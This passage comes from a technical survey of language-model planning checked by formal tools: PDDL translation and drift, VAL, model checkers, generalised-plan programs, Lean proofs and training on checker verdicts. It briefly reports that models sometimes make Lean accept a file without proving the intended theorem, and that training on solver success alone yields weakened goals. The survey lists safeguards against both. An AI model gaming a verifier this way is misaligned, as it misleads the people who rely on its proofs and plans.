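- The actions had to have matching preconditions and effects, and the plan had to work when replayed under the reference rules.

Faithful success is the share of all tasks that the planner solves and that pass this comparison. Drift is the share of solved tasks that fail it. The figures below are averages over four PlanBench domains.

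| Percentage | Solved | Faithful success | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 35.5 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| LLM+P with Qwen2.5-7B, up to six attempts | 34.8 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Untrained repair loop, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 37.5 | 24.7 |
| Untrained repair loop, GPT-4o | 54.3 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Training on solver success only | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| Actor, judge and editor | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 |

With training on solver success alone, more than a third of the solved problems were unfaithful, as the wet-paint example would suggest. The most common fault was a weakened goal. With all three roles, faithful success was much higher and drift fell to 6.4%. Nearly half of the remaining drift came from errors in the action rules.

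The headline comparison, 70.8% against 35.5%, is between a trained Qwen model and an untrained GPT-4o. The repair loop with untrained Qwen is a better baseline because it uses the same model and the same limit of six planner calls. The trained model beats it by 21 points on solved tasks and 29 on faithful ones. The LLM+P baseline also looks weak. With GPT-4o, it solved none of the Gripper tasks, but in LLM+P's own tests and a later rerun, it solved 95% to 100% when a person supplied the domain model.

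It is less clear why the judge helps. It learns to predict whether the planner will succeed, and the planner can also succeed on unfaithful problems. Zhang and colleagues prove that the judge's score is close to true correctness if solved problems are rarely wrong, but that assumption is in doubt. Even so, the judge's scores averaged 0.48 for solved but unfaithful problems and 0.76 for faithful ones. Perhaps unfaithful problems tend to resemble those on which the planner fails. The results without the judge are also inconsistent. On obfuscated Blocksworld, one table reports 13% faithful success without the judge, while another reports 0% success of any kind for the actor and editor alone.

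### Plans that pass validation and fail in the simulator

In *LAPI(S)2*, Musumeci, Drid and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both the domain model and the task file for 20 problems in each of seven competition domains. They then ran the plans in a simulator built from the correct domain model. Every plan from their full system passed symbolic validation, but only 73% ran in the simulator. The share that ran was 90% in Blocksworld and 35% in Storage.

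Even the 73% required help that a user wouldn't normally have. The full system received feedback from the simulator, so someone must already have written the correct rules. Without that feedback, no system produced a plan that ran. Plans that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote directly also scored 0%. That score probably understates their planning ability, since recent models do well in other tests. Plans had to use the simulator's exact action names and arguments, with a language model translating between the plans' vocabulary and the simulator's, so some of the failures may come from mismatched names.

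A second study, *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026), avoids that difficulty by supplying the domain model and asking only for the task file. Its loop accepts a file if it parses, fits the domain model, leads to a plan that VAL accepts, and passes a check by a critic, another language model that compares the file with the request. The model writing the file has three attempts. After the loop ends, a program compares the file with the benchmark's reference, ignoring object names.

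The results in the table come from prompts without worked examples. Planetarium is a benchmark for translating descriptions into PDDL. PDDL 2.1 is a later version that adds time and numerical quantities, such as fuel.

| Percentage of tasks | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: matches reference | PDDL 2.1: accepted | PDDL 2.1: matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
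| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 81.4 | 98.3 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 93.3 | 25.0 |

Some of the 93% of GPT-5.5's PDDL 2.1 files that didn't match their references may still be faithful because, as Rosa and colleagues point out, the same task can have more than one correct encoding. On Planetarium, they also ran a more lenient test, which fills in facts that a goal implies but doesn't state. By that test, all of Opus 4.7's files were equivalent to their references, although only 76.7% matched exactly. No such test exists for their PDDL 2.1 tasks, so the share of faithful files could be anywhere from the match rate to 100%.

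Repair sometimes moved files away from the reference. On depot, logistics and satellite tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's first attempts matched the reference 66.7% of the time and its final ones only 56.7%, while the share that the loop accepted rose slightly. The critic is a likely cause. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its judgements by hand and found 13 correct. It rejected 8 of 17 faithful files and accepted 3 of 7 unfaithful ones.

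### Declaring the problem through tools

Saraiva and Kirste changed how the model writes the problem by having it call tools that declare an object, a starting fact or a goal. A planning library called Unified Planning stores the formal problem and rejects any declaration that doesn't fit the domain model, such as a goal with two arguments for a predicate that takes one. The model receives the updated problem after each change and can undo individual declarations. It must also review the whole problem once before the planner runs.

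The study tested two open models on 2,550 tasks in Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. A formalisation counted as accurate only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from object names.

| Percentage of tasks | Qwen 3.5 122B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Inexact when writing PDDL as text | 7.06 | 5.53 |
| Inexact when using the tools | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Invalid plan when using the tools | 0.08 | 0.47 |

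Accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% in every domain as the tasks grew, whereas direct PDDL writing got worse. Some inexact formalisations still led to valid plans, so the last row is lower than the one above it.

The structured format and the library's checks seem to have mattered more than working in small steps or the final review. GPT-OSS often declared the entire problem in one call, including for 63% of the Blocksworld tasks, and runs that used this shortcut were still 99.5% accurate. The final review turned an inexact problem into an exact one in only 2.7% of runs. The library rejected 1,612 of 92,845 calls, and 43% of the rejected changes would have made the problem inaccurate. The text-only baseline had no such checks, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the format.

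The library still can't detect a missing constraint. In the wet-paint example, it would accept table-ok(c) because that is a legal declaration about a real block. The high scores also depend on clear requests, but real users leave things out and write ambiguously. A program generated each request from its reference problem by template, so every formal fact had a matching phrase in the text.

### Is it better to plan or to formalise?

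Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, compared the two roles directly. They wrote 100 one-sentence constraints for Blocksworld and 100 for CoinCollector, a game about finding a coin in a house. One requires that if the red block moves, the yellow block must move immediately afterwards. Another forbids stacks more than one block high, which can make a task unsolvable.

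The model worked either as a planner, writing the plan itself, or as a formaliser. A formaliser wrote both the rules and the task in PDDL or one of three other formal languages, and a solver then searched for a plan. VAL tested the resulting plan against a correct formal version of the constrained task, so the model earned no credit for making the task easier by dropping the constraint.

Direct planning did better than formalising overall, with and without constraints. The added sentence often halved scores, whether the model planned or formalised, and even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the test, did around 30% worse. Without the constraints, formalising held up better on tasks with 50 blocks and on obfuscated Blocksworld, but it lost both advantages once they were added. On the obfuscated tasks, the formalisers' scores fell by two thirds or more.

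Although PDDL3 is a version of PDDL with special syntax for constraints, the models did worse with it than with ordinary PDDL because they made more syntax errors. They also did better with ordinary PDDL than with SMT constraints in most cases.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* reports the opposite result. Its trained Llama model, which wrote the formal problem for a planner to solve, scored 78.0% in Logistics, while the best of six larger models that planned directly scored 56.8%. In Blocksworld, the scores were 87.3% and 82.0%. (These were obfuscated tasks from PlanBench, which may explain the low Blocksworld score for GPT-5.2 reported earlier.) But the Llama model got credit whenever the planner solved its file, even if the file didn't match the request. It had also trained on other Logistics tasks from the same benchmark.

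Differences in who writes the rules probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. Saraiva and Kirste supplied the domain model, so their language models only had to list objects, facts and goals. Huang and colleagues also asked for the rules, which a constraint often changes. The wet-paint request, for example, needs a predicate and a precondition on put-down that standard Blocksworld lacks.

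### Translating for a model checker

A language model can also translate a finished plan into a form that a model checker can test. In the experiment by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-5 turned each fact into a true-or-false variable and each action into an update that happens only if its preconditions hold. Another variable, called stage, counts the steps of the plan. The goal becomes F(goal), which means "the goal holds at some point" in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about time. The model checker NuSMV then tests whether the plan makes that formula true.

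GPT-5's translations gave an F1 score of 96.3%. F1 combines precision (the share of plans marked valid that are valid, here 99.4%) with recall (the share of valid plans marked valid, here 93.3%). These figures leave out the 6.87% of cases in which NuSMV couldn't read the translation. Counting those as errors would lower the accuracy to about 89%, well below GPT-5's accuracy when it judged the plans itself.

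The high precision means that few invalid plans passed verification, which may seem surprising after the wet-paint example. A likely reason is that the plan is fixed before the translation. A random translation error will usually make a valid plan fail, whereas a planner searching a mistranslated problem can find a plan that works only because of the mistake. Still, Ramani and colleagues found some translations that passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent.

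*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets the user check the translation. GPT-4 extracts rules from a request, sorts them into types such as fixed times or required orders, and writes each one as a temporal-logic formula. It then translates the formulas back into ordinary language so the user can approve the correct rules, ask for new versions of the others, and set how strictly each rule applies. A model checker tests GPT-4's plan against the approved rules and reports any violations, for up to three rounds.

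In one scenario, a counsellor has to escort three family members from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. If the first attempts fail, the counsellor can relax a rule and try again. When a request is impossible, this is better than silently dropping a constraint, because the user decides which rule to relax.

In a study with 12 participants, VeriPlan improved people's ratings of the plans' quality, the system's usability and their own satisfaction. Those ratings don't measure whether the approved formulas were correct. Mistakes can go unnoticed, as in one of VeriPlan's published example formulas. The natural-language rule requires all four people to eventually reach the second room, but the formula lists person 1 four times and omits the others, so a plan that moved only person 1 would satisfy it.

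### Catching a wrong translation

Comparing the file with a reference problem would catch the wet-paint error. This is the standard method in research, but a user who already had a correct formal problem wouldn't need a translation. References can also be wrong. Vaccarino and colleagues found that exactly half of the 6,172 floor-tile tasks in Planetarium have descriptions that disagree with their references. Opus 4.7's perfect score for equivalence on Planetarium is therefore puzzling, unless the 60 tasks it was tested on happened to exclude the faulty ones. EgRAT, the system that repairs domain models, needs only a set of tasks known to be solvable or unsolvable, rather than a full reference.

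Deterministic diagnosis does not need a reference. Vaccarino and colleagues built DRAGO, a system that uses fixed rules to find faults instead of asking a language model for a critique. For PDDL, it compares the number of objects in the request with the number in the file. It also looks for goals that would be unreachable even if actions never made any fact false, because those goals must also be unreachable in the real task. A language model then edits the file, and DRAGO keeps the edit only if the number of serious faults goes down.

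DRAGO's main benefit is that it rarely breaks a correct file. Across logic, constraint and planning tasks, it broke 1.3% of the translations that were already right, compared with 11.8% when the language model reviewed its own work. On the planning tasks, DRAGO fixed 104 files and broke 12, while self-review fixed 159 and broke 254. The effect on accuracy was smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 79.7% to 80.3% with DRAGO and fell to 70.3% with self-review. Faulty descriptions in that sample limited the best possible score to 80.7%.

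DRAGO would probably miss the wet-paint error, because the number of blocks is right, the goal is reachable and the plan runs. Vaccarino and colleagues acknowledge that a missing goal or constraint is the main blind spot of their method, because the method has no error to detect when a file runs cleanly.

A round-trip check can find missing constraints. It translates the formal problem back into ordinary language and compares the result with the request. If a language model does both the translation and the comparison, it may restate the request instead of the formal problem, or miss a difference between them. The critic in the study by Rosa and colleagues was right only about half the time. Translating the problem back with a fixed template is safer. Several of these benchmarks already use templates to turn PDDL into sentences, and the same method could show users what the model wrote. In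 the wet-paint example, the translation would include the sentence "block c may go on the table".

The user then has to notice that sentence. That's easy with three blocks, but the largest Rovers tasks in Saraiva and Kirste's test contain more than 350 declarations. Showing only the goals and the rules that differ from the standard domain model would shorten the list. VeriPlan similarly asks users to approve rules but not every fact about the starting state. Users could still miss the wet-paint error if the rule about table-ok is right and the mistake is in the starting facts.

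## Can one check cover every problem in a domain?

A loop that checks finished plans has to start again with every new problem. A delivery company, for example, has new packages every morning, but its rules for loading and driving stay the same. Because the rules don't change, a language model can write one program that produces plans for the whole domain without further calls to the model. The checker then has to test the program, not just a single plan.

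### Letting the model write the rules of the search

To search for a plan, a program needs two functions. A successor function returns every state that one action can lead to from a given state. A goal test returns true if a state satisfies the goal. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, had a language model write both in Python while a person gave feedback on the code. Ordinary search algorithms then used the functions to solve every instance of four kinds of problem, including Blocksworld and Game of 24. This took only a few model calls per domain, while the methods they compared it with needed hundreds of thousands and solved fewer problems.

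Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the person's feedback with tests. Their system, AutoToS, works in four steps:

1. The model writes both functions.
2. AutoToS runs the goal test on states with known answers. In Game of 24, [24] should pass and [24, 1] should fail, because a number is left over.
3. AutoToS runs a search on a few example problems and applies a simple test to every new state. A move in Game of 24 combines two numbers into one, so the list must get shorter by exactly one.
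4. AutoToS checks that the successor function returns certain known successors.

If a test fails, the next prompt includes the state that exposed the error. For example, some models wrote code that removed every copy of the two numbers it had combined. From [1, 1, 4, 6], adding 1 and 4 should give [1, 5, 6], but this code also removes the other 1 and returns [6, 5], an error the length test catches.

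The table shows the average accuracy for three of the five models, with the average number of model calls per domain in brackets. The averages cover only runs that passed the tests in step 4.

| Problem | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o-mini | Calls with a person's feedback (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 100% (3.4) | 100% (3.4) | 100% (8.8) | 2.2 |
| Logic questions | 100% (2.6) | 100% (2.0) | 100% (4.8) | 2.6 |
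| Small crosswords | 100% (5.8) | 100% (4.0) | 100% (9.6) | 3.8 |
| Blocksworld | 100% (2.0) | 86% (3.2) | 83% (10.0) | 3.8 |
| Sokoban | 93% (2.2) | 73% (2.6) | 97% (6.4) | not tested |

The best of five runs reached 100% in 23 of the 25 combinations of model and domain. The test problems were small or medium-sized because unguided search is too slow for large ones.

The search's guarantees depend on its successor function and goal test. If *R*(*s*) is the set of states that really can follow *s*, the successor function is sound when succ(*s*) ⊆ *R*(*s*) for every *s*, and complete when succ(*s*) ⊇ *R*(*s*) for every *s*. A goal test is sound if it rejects every non-goal state and complete if it accepts every goal state. When both functions are sound, every plan the search finds is valid. If they are also complete and the search runs out of states, no plan exists.

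Passing the tests doesn't prove that a function is sound or complete. In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a function that checked for walls but not for other boxes, so the player could push one box onto another. No test covered overlapping objects, so the code passed every test but solved no problems correctly. Cao and colleagues therefore validated every solution separately, using VAL for Blocksworld and Sokoban. VAL can catch invalid plans from an unsound function, but it can't reveal plans that the search missed because the function was incomplete.

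### Programs that plan without searching

A generalised plan is a program that takes any problem in a domain and writes a plan for it directly, usually with loops and conditions instead of a search. Spanner is a good example. A worker walks down a one-way corridor from a shed to a gate. Spanners lie along the way, loose nuts are waiting at the gate, and each spanner works only once. A short program is enough:

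```
walk from the shed to the gate, picking up every usable spanner
for each loose nut at the gate:
    tighten it with a spanner that is still usable
```

Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write such programs in Python. They gave it Python errors and repair advice from VAL for up to four rounds. GPT-4's programs solved 80% to 100% of the test problems in four of seven domains, but only 10% in Spanner. GPT-4 usually proposed collecting all the spanners before tightening any nuts, and often assumed that the worker could walk back. In that version of Spanner the nuts were spread along the corridor, so the worker had to tighten each one on the way past. Collecting all the spanners first is correct when every nut is at the gate. Whether a generalised plan is correct therefore depends on which problems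 it has to solve, which the PDDL domain model doesn't specify.

Later programs were much better. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, made the model write its strategy as pseudocode first. To test the strategy, a model followed the pseudocode to produce plans for small problems, and VAL checked those plans. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the final programs solved an average of 82% of test problems across 17 domains. In 14 domains, at least one run produced a program that solved every test problem. Stein and colleagues read those programs and concluded that each one solves every problem its domain's problem generator can produce. A perfect test score was therefore a good sign that a program was correct here, but experts had to read the program to confirm it.

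The models still relied on meaningful names. GPT-4o's programs averaged 76% on seven domains, and still did when the names were replaced with sensible ones from a different scenario, such as a squirrel moving nuts between trees instead of a ferry moving cars. The average fell to 35% with names like "action_1".

### Repairing a program with a counterexample

A failed test usually shows that a program is wrong, but not where its reasoning fails. A formal property can be more informative because a violation identifies a particular state. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) used this idea in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* to improve heuristics, which are functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal.

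Their planner uses hill climbing, which moves to any next state with a lower estimate and never backtracks, so it gets stuck when there is no such state. They therefore required the heuristic to be direct. This means that every non-goal state the planner can reach from the initial state through moves that lower the estimate must offer another such move, and none of these moves may lead to a dead end. Hill climbing with a direct heuristic always reaches the goal.

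In one Blocksworld problem, block 1 is on block 2 and block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, subtracted one if the hand was holding a block, and added two for a blocked destination. But it noticed this kind of blockage only once a block was in the hand:

```
start:                           2 × 2          = 4
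after lifting block 1 or 3:      2 × 2 − 1 + 2  = 5
```

Both possible moves raise the estimate, so hill climbing stops immediately. The checker returned a counterexample of this kind, with the state, its estimate and the estimates of the states that follow. The final heuristic detects at the start that each block is in the other's way and gives the starting state a value of 6, so lifting either block now lowers the estimate to 5.

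The checker looks for violations in a set of small training problems and stops at the first violation it finds. Gemini needed to generate an average of 3.4 heuristics per domain, while an earlier method from the same group always generates 25 and keeps the best. Evaluating Gemini's heuristics took about 11 minutes per domain, compared with 206 processor-hours for the earlier method.

| Problems solved, out of 900 | Search that can backtrack | Hill climbing |
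|---|---|---|
| FF, a standard heuristic | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 generated heuristics | 573 | 430 |
| Repair without counterexamples | 573 | 412 |
| Repair with counterexamples | not tested | 623 |

The repair loop without counterexamples reported which problem the heuristic had failed to solve and how many states the search had tried. Its goal was also different, since it aimed for a heuristic that solved more problems, not a direct one. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the counterexamples from the benefit of aiming for a direct heuristic.

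Pereira and colleagues describe the heuristics as effectively direct on the larger test problems because only one of 2,700 test runs got stuck. But about 830 runs, including two thirds of those in Sokoban, hit the time limit and could have got stuck later. Hill climbing also follows only one path, while directness must hold for every path of improving moves.

A faulty heuristic is less dangerous than a faulty successor function. The planner takes its action rules from the PDDL file, so a bad heuristic can stop the planner from finding a plan but can't make it return an invalid one.

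### Shorter plans

Most generalised plans are designed only to reach the goal. Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), in *GenePlan*, also tried to keep them short. Their system keeps a population of Python programs and scores each by the average length of its plans on training problems, with a large penalty for failures. The system gives GPT-4o several of the better programs with their scores, and GPT-4o writes a new one that combines and changes them. After ten generations, the system keeps the best program.

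The evaluation compared GenePlan with Fast Downward, a classical planner, on 30 test problems in each of eight domains. A plan's score is the length of the shortest plan any method found for that problem, divided by the plan's own length. The best possible score is 1, and an unsolved problem scores 0.

| Domain | Fast Downward, 30 minutes | GenePlan |
|---|---|---|
| Packing items by weight | 1.00 | 1.00 |
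| Hiking | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Ferries | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Robot with two grippers | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Lifts in several buildings | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Research projects | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Trading | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Newspaper delivery | 0.70 | 0.94 |

GenePlan averaged 0.91, Fast Downward averaged 0.93, and programs GPT-4o wrote with Silver and colleagues' method averaged 0.64. GenePlan solved all 240 problems, while Fast Downward missed a few in trading and newspaper delivery. But GenePlan's plans for research projects were much longer than Fast Downward's, and it solved no problems when all the names were removed.

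### A proof for every instance

A program that solves every test problem might still fail on the next one. In September 2026, Stein and colleagues replaced test results with proofs in Lean. Lean is both a theorem prover and a programming language, so the planning program and the proof about it can share the same definitions.

A fixed converter, with no language model in it, translates the PDDL domain into Lean. Each object becomes a number and each predicate becomes a function that returns true or false. Each action becomes two functions, one for its preconditions and one for its effects. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then writes a program, solve(*s*, *g*), that takes a starting state *s* and a goal *g* and returns a plan. Lean has to accept the code, and VAL has to accept its plans for six small problems, before the model attempts this theorem:

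∀*s* ∀*g*: ValidInit(*s*) ∧ ValidGoal(*s*, *g*) → ValidPlan(*π*, *s*) ∧ SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(*π*, *s*), *g*), where *π* = solve(*s*, *g*)

ValidInit and ValidGoal define which starting states and goals are permitted. ValidPlan means that every action is possible when its turn comes, and runPlan returns the final state. In words, for every permitted starting state and goal, the program returns a plan that can be carried out and that reaches the goal. In Spanner, the worker can follow the plan and tighten every nut, however long the corridor is and however many nuts there are.

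The Spanner program limits its walk to as many steps as there are objects in the problem, so a proof must show that the worker reaches the gate within that limit. The limit is high enough because the corridor has no loops, so the worker visits each location at most once, and every location is an object. The proof must also show that the spanners don't run out. The worker arrives with at least as many usable spanners as there are loose nuts, and each repair uses one spanner and tightens one nut. Induction extends both arguments to corridors of any length and any number of nuts.

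GPT-5.6-Sol first tried to write each proof in one piece, with up to six rounds of corrections based on Lean's error messages. This worked in 7 of 13 domains. In the other six, including Spanner, its first reply was that the proof was too complex to give all at once. For these, it wrote a sketch that listed smaller statements (lemmas), some of which it could leave unproved at first. Lean checked the pieces one by one, and the model revised only the piece that failed. Five of the six proofs then succeeded. The Spanner proof took 36 exchanges with the model, and no piece needed more than four corrections.

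Models sometimes find ways to make Lean accept a file without proving the intended result. The system therefore rejects code that redefines notation, confirms that the theorem exactly matches the required one, looks for extra assumptions and rechecks the finished file from scratch.

The thirteenth domain was Transport, in which vehicles deliver packages. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a program that solved all the easy and medium test problems from the 2023 planning competition, but the model couldn't complete the proof that the program was correct. The program may well be correct even without a proof, but its users have only the test results to rely on, as with the earlier Python programs. In Rovers, by contrast, the best Python program from 2025 solved only 60% of the test problems, and there is now a program with a proof that covers every permitted problem.

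Stein and colleagues deliberately selected the 13 domains from the 17 in the 2025 study, rather than sampling them at random. They left out one that was nearly a duplicate, one for which models struggle to find any general strategy, and two for which it is hard to specify which problems are solvable.

### What people still supply

People write the constraints that define which problems are permitted. For Spanner, these include a corridor without loops, nuts that all start loose, and at least as many spanners as nuts. If the constraints allow an unsolvable problem, the theorem is false, so no proof exists. For example, with two nuts and one spanner, the Spanner program would tighten one nut and skip the other without reporting an error.

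Constraints that are too strict are harder to notice. If they contradict each other, no problem satisfies them and the theorem is true of any program. If they only exclude some real problems, the proof is sound but doesn't cover those problems. Lean can't compare the constraints with what the user had in mind, which is also the difficulty in the wet-paint example. Checking that known problems satisfy the constraints would catch some of these mistakes.

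People also list invariants, which are facts that stay true throughout any plan, such as that every nut is either loose or tightened. The model proves that each action preserves them. The invariants follow from the constraints and the action rules, so listing them mainly saves the model from discovering them. The researchers also checked the strategies from the earlier study and corrected them where necessary before giving them to GPT-5.6-Sol. The experiment therefore shows that the model can implement a good strategy and prove it correct, but it doesn't test whether the model can find one.

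The theorem doesn't cover the length of the plans either. The Spanner program picks up every usable spanner, so with ten spanners and two nuts its plan includes eight useless actions. GenePlan's scoring would penalise this, but its programs come without a proof, so their plans still need checking one at a time.

### When is a program worth the cost?

Writing a program takes more time at the start, but running it on each problem takes almost none. If the program takes time *T* to create and *r* to run per problem, and another method takes *m* per problem, the program saves time overall after more than *T*/(*m* − *r*) problems. GenePlan took about 11 minutes and $1.82 per domain to produce a program, which then took half a second per problem. It saved time over Fast Downward, which was searching for short plans, after 2 problems in trading but only after 355 in hiking, where Fast Downward takes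 less than three seconds per problem.

The saving is larger compared with a loop that calls a language model for every problem. In AutoToS, GPT-4o wrote working Blocksworld functions in two calls, and they solved all 502 test problems. One call per problem, the minimum for such a loop, would have meant 251 times as many calls. A Lean proof takes somewhat more work. Producing the program and its proof took between 9 and 54 minutes per domain, not counting the work of writing the constraints.

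For a single problem, or for rules that change every time, checking each plan in a loop takes less work. Some domains also have no simple strategy for a program to follow. When Murray and colleagues tried GenePlan on Sokoban, GPT-4o wrote a search algorithm that solved none of the problems, while Fast Downward solved most of them.

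## Can a checker's verdicts be trained into the model?

Most of the systems so far use a verdict to accept or reject one output, then start the next task with the same model. Training can instead use verdicts to change the model's weights, so that more of its first attempts are valid. There are three main ways to do this:

- With explained examples, the model studies correct and broken plans, each with an account of why its steps work or fail.
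- With filtering, the model writes many outputs, the checker discards the ones it rejects, and the model trains on the rest.
- With reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs for the same task. The verdicts give each output a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### PDDL-Instruct

PDDL-Instruct, by Verma and colleagues, trains a model in two phases. The first phase trains the model on plans with an explanation of every action. Some of these plans contain deliberate errors, such as a precondition that doesn't hold, a wrong effect, or a failure to reach the goal.

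In the second phase, the model writes each plan as a chain of states and actions. In the earlier example with two blocks on a table, the first link of a correct chain lists the facts of the starting state, the action pick-up(a), and the facts of the next state, where the hand holds block a.

VAL checks every link, and training tries to reduce a number called the loss. For one link, the loss is

(number of wrong facts in the next state) + 0.1 × (penalty)

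The penalty is 0 if VAL accepts the action, 1 for a failed precondition or a wrong effect, and 1.5 for a missed goal. Suppose the model writes handempty in the next state and leaves out holding(a). The loss is 2 for the two wrong facts plus 0.1 times the penalty of 1, or 2.1. A second loss covers the whole plan, with a penalty of 2 if VAL rejects it and a smaller term for misjudging whether it is valid. The paper doesn't explain how the training turns counts and fixed penalties into a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights.

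The model then writes new chains and trains on VAL's feedback again, for up to 10 or 15 rounds. Binary feedback labels each step valid or invalid, although the published example also includes VAL's log, where the failed action is listed. Detailed feedback adds VAL's repair advice and an explanation of each action.

The table shows the percentage of valid plans on 100 test tasks per domain, with up to 15 rounds of feedback in training. The version with only the second phase used detailed feedback.

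| Model and domain | Untrained | First phase only | Second phase only | Both, binary | Both, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 72 | 89 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B, obfuscated Blocksworld | 1 | 32 | 17 | 49 | 64 |
| Llama-3-8B, Logistics | 11 | 23 | 45 | 72 | 79 |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 35 | 41 | 76 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-4, obfuscated Blocksworld | 3 | 17 | 19 | 44 | 59 |
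| GPT-4, Logistics | 6 | 27 | 51 | 69 | 78 |

Detailed feedback did better in every row, by 5 to 15 points, with the largest gains in the obfuscated domain, which still remained the hardest. Llama's most common error there was applying an action's effects incorrectly, which invalidated 12.4% of the plans.

VAL checks the plans but not the sentences that explain them. One published training example correctly rejects the plan `stack(a, b), stack(b, c)` because the hand is empty. The replacement it gives is `pick-up(a), stack(a, b), pick-up(b), stack(b, c)`, which also fails because b is no longer clear once a is on top of it. VAL's checks also don't show whether the model used its written states to choose the actions.

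During the test, VAL scored the finished plans but gave the models no feedback, so a trained model can run without a checker. But 6% of Llama's plans for Blocksworld and 36% of its plans for the obfuscated version were still invalid, and identifying them required VAL.

### New tasks and new domains

Verma and colleagues describe their test set as including unseen domains, but they don't name any domain they kept out of training. Their results therefore show how the models handle new tasks in familiar domains. Studies of fine-tuned planners often lack tests outside the training distribution, and *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) had already criticised optimistic studies for this.

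In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 40,000 examples from ten competition domains. Each example contained a domain model, a task and a plan that VAL had accepted. After three passes through the data, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new tasks in those ten domains. It wrote no valid plans for 500 tasks from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

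The failed plans in the new domains mostly had correct syntax and seldom broke a precondition. Instead, they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned something about following unfamiliar rules, but not how to choose actions that lead to an unfamiliar goal.

Two changes to the training data tested how much the model relied on the way a task was written. One replaced all names with arbitrary symbols, which lowered the score in the ten familiar domains to 71.4%. The score in Maintenance fell from 98% to 0%, while the score in Blocksworld rose from 90% to 100%. Each task had its own set of symbols, so the change removed both the meaning of the names and their consistency across tasks.

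The other change removed timestamps and brackets from the plans but kept every action. The average score fell to 72.2%, and the Blocksworld score fell from 90% to 4%. Some of that drop may be noise, since Belcamino and colleagues trained each version only once. Even with the original format, the Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% to 90% over the three passes.

A score of zero from one small model doesn't show that language models in general can't plan in new domains. Larger models may do better, and the choice of training plans may matter. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained versions of Gemma 2 9B on different kinds of valid plan. Simple classifiers could then predict from the models' internal states whether an action was valid, along with some of the facts about the current state. The models generally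 learned the rules better from random sequences of valid actions than from a planner's solutions, because the random sequences covered more of the possible states. But knowing which actions are valid wouldn't by itself fix the wandering in Rover and Briefcase.

### Training on accepted outputs

Filtering needs no explanations and no reference plans. If *V*(*x*, *y*) is the checker's verdict on output *y* for task *x*, the training set is every pair that the checker accepts, and training minimises

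−Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

over those pairs, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the output.

In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) used this method on Blocksworld tasks in which the state changes partway through a plan and the model has to write a new one. Qwen3-14B can answer directly or reason at length first. Salas gave it up to eight attempts with reasoning at each of 32 tasks and kept the first plan that VAL accepted for each task, which produced 24 plans. Salas then trained the same model on these plans to answer without reasoning.

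On 80 new tasks, the untrained model solved 1 without reasoning and 30 with it. After training, it solved 57 without reasoning and used about 1/86 as many tokens as the reasoning mode. Salas repeated the training with eight other random seeds, and the trained models each solved between 45 and 70 tasks.

Twenty-four examples seem too few to teach planning from scratch. The model could already find such plans by reasoning, so the training probably made an existing skill quicker and more reliable. All the tasks had five or six blocks, so the results don't show whether the skill extends to tasks with more blocks. Filtering also tends to favour easier tasks, because it leaves out any task with no accepted plan, as it did for eight of the 32 tasks here.

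Salas also tested whether it mattered that VAL chose the plans. Three selectors each picked one plan per task from the same 52 candidates:

| Selector | Valid plans among the 24 chosen | New tasks solved after training, average over eight seeds |
|---|---|---|
| VAL | 24 | 39.0% |
| The model itself | 20 | 35.8% |
| A rule that checked only the format | 15 | 27.3% |

VAL's lead over the other two was not statistically reliable. The results varied widely between seeds, and with one seed the model's own choices were clearly better. The comparison between VAL and the model was also a weak test, because their training sets differed in only four plans.

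A checker can also filter training examples of how to repair a formal problem. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) started with a repair loop like those described earlier for PDDL files. The loop has 21 routines, such as one that fixes syntax and one that suggests missing starting facts, and a large language model normally chooses which to run next. The researchers recorded GPT-5-mini's choices, kept only the runs that ended with a plan VAL accepted, and trained a small model to imitate the choices in those runs.

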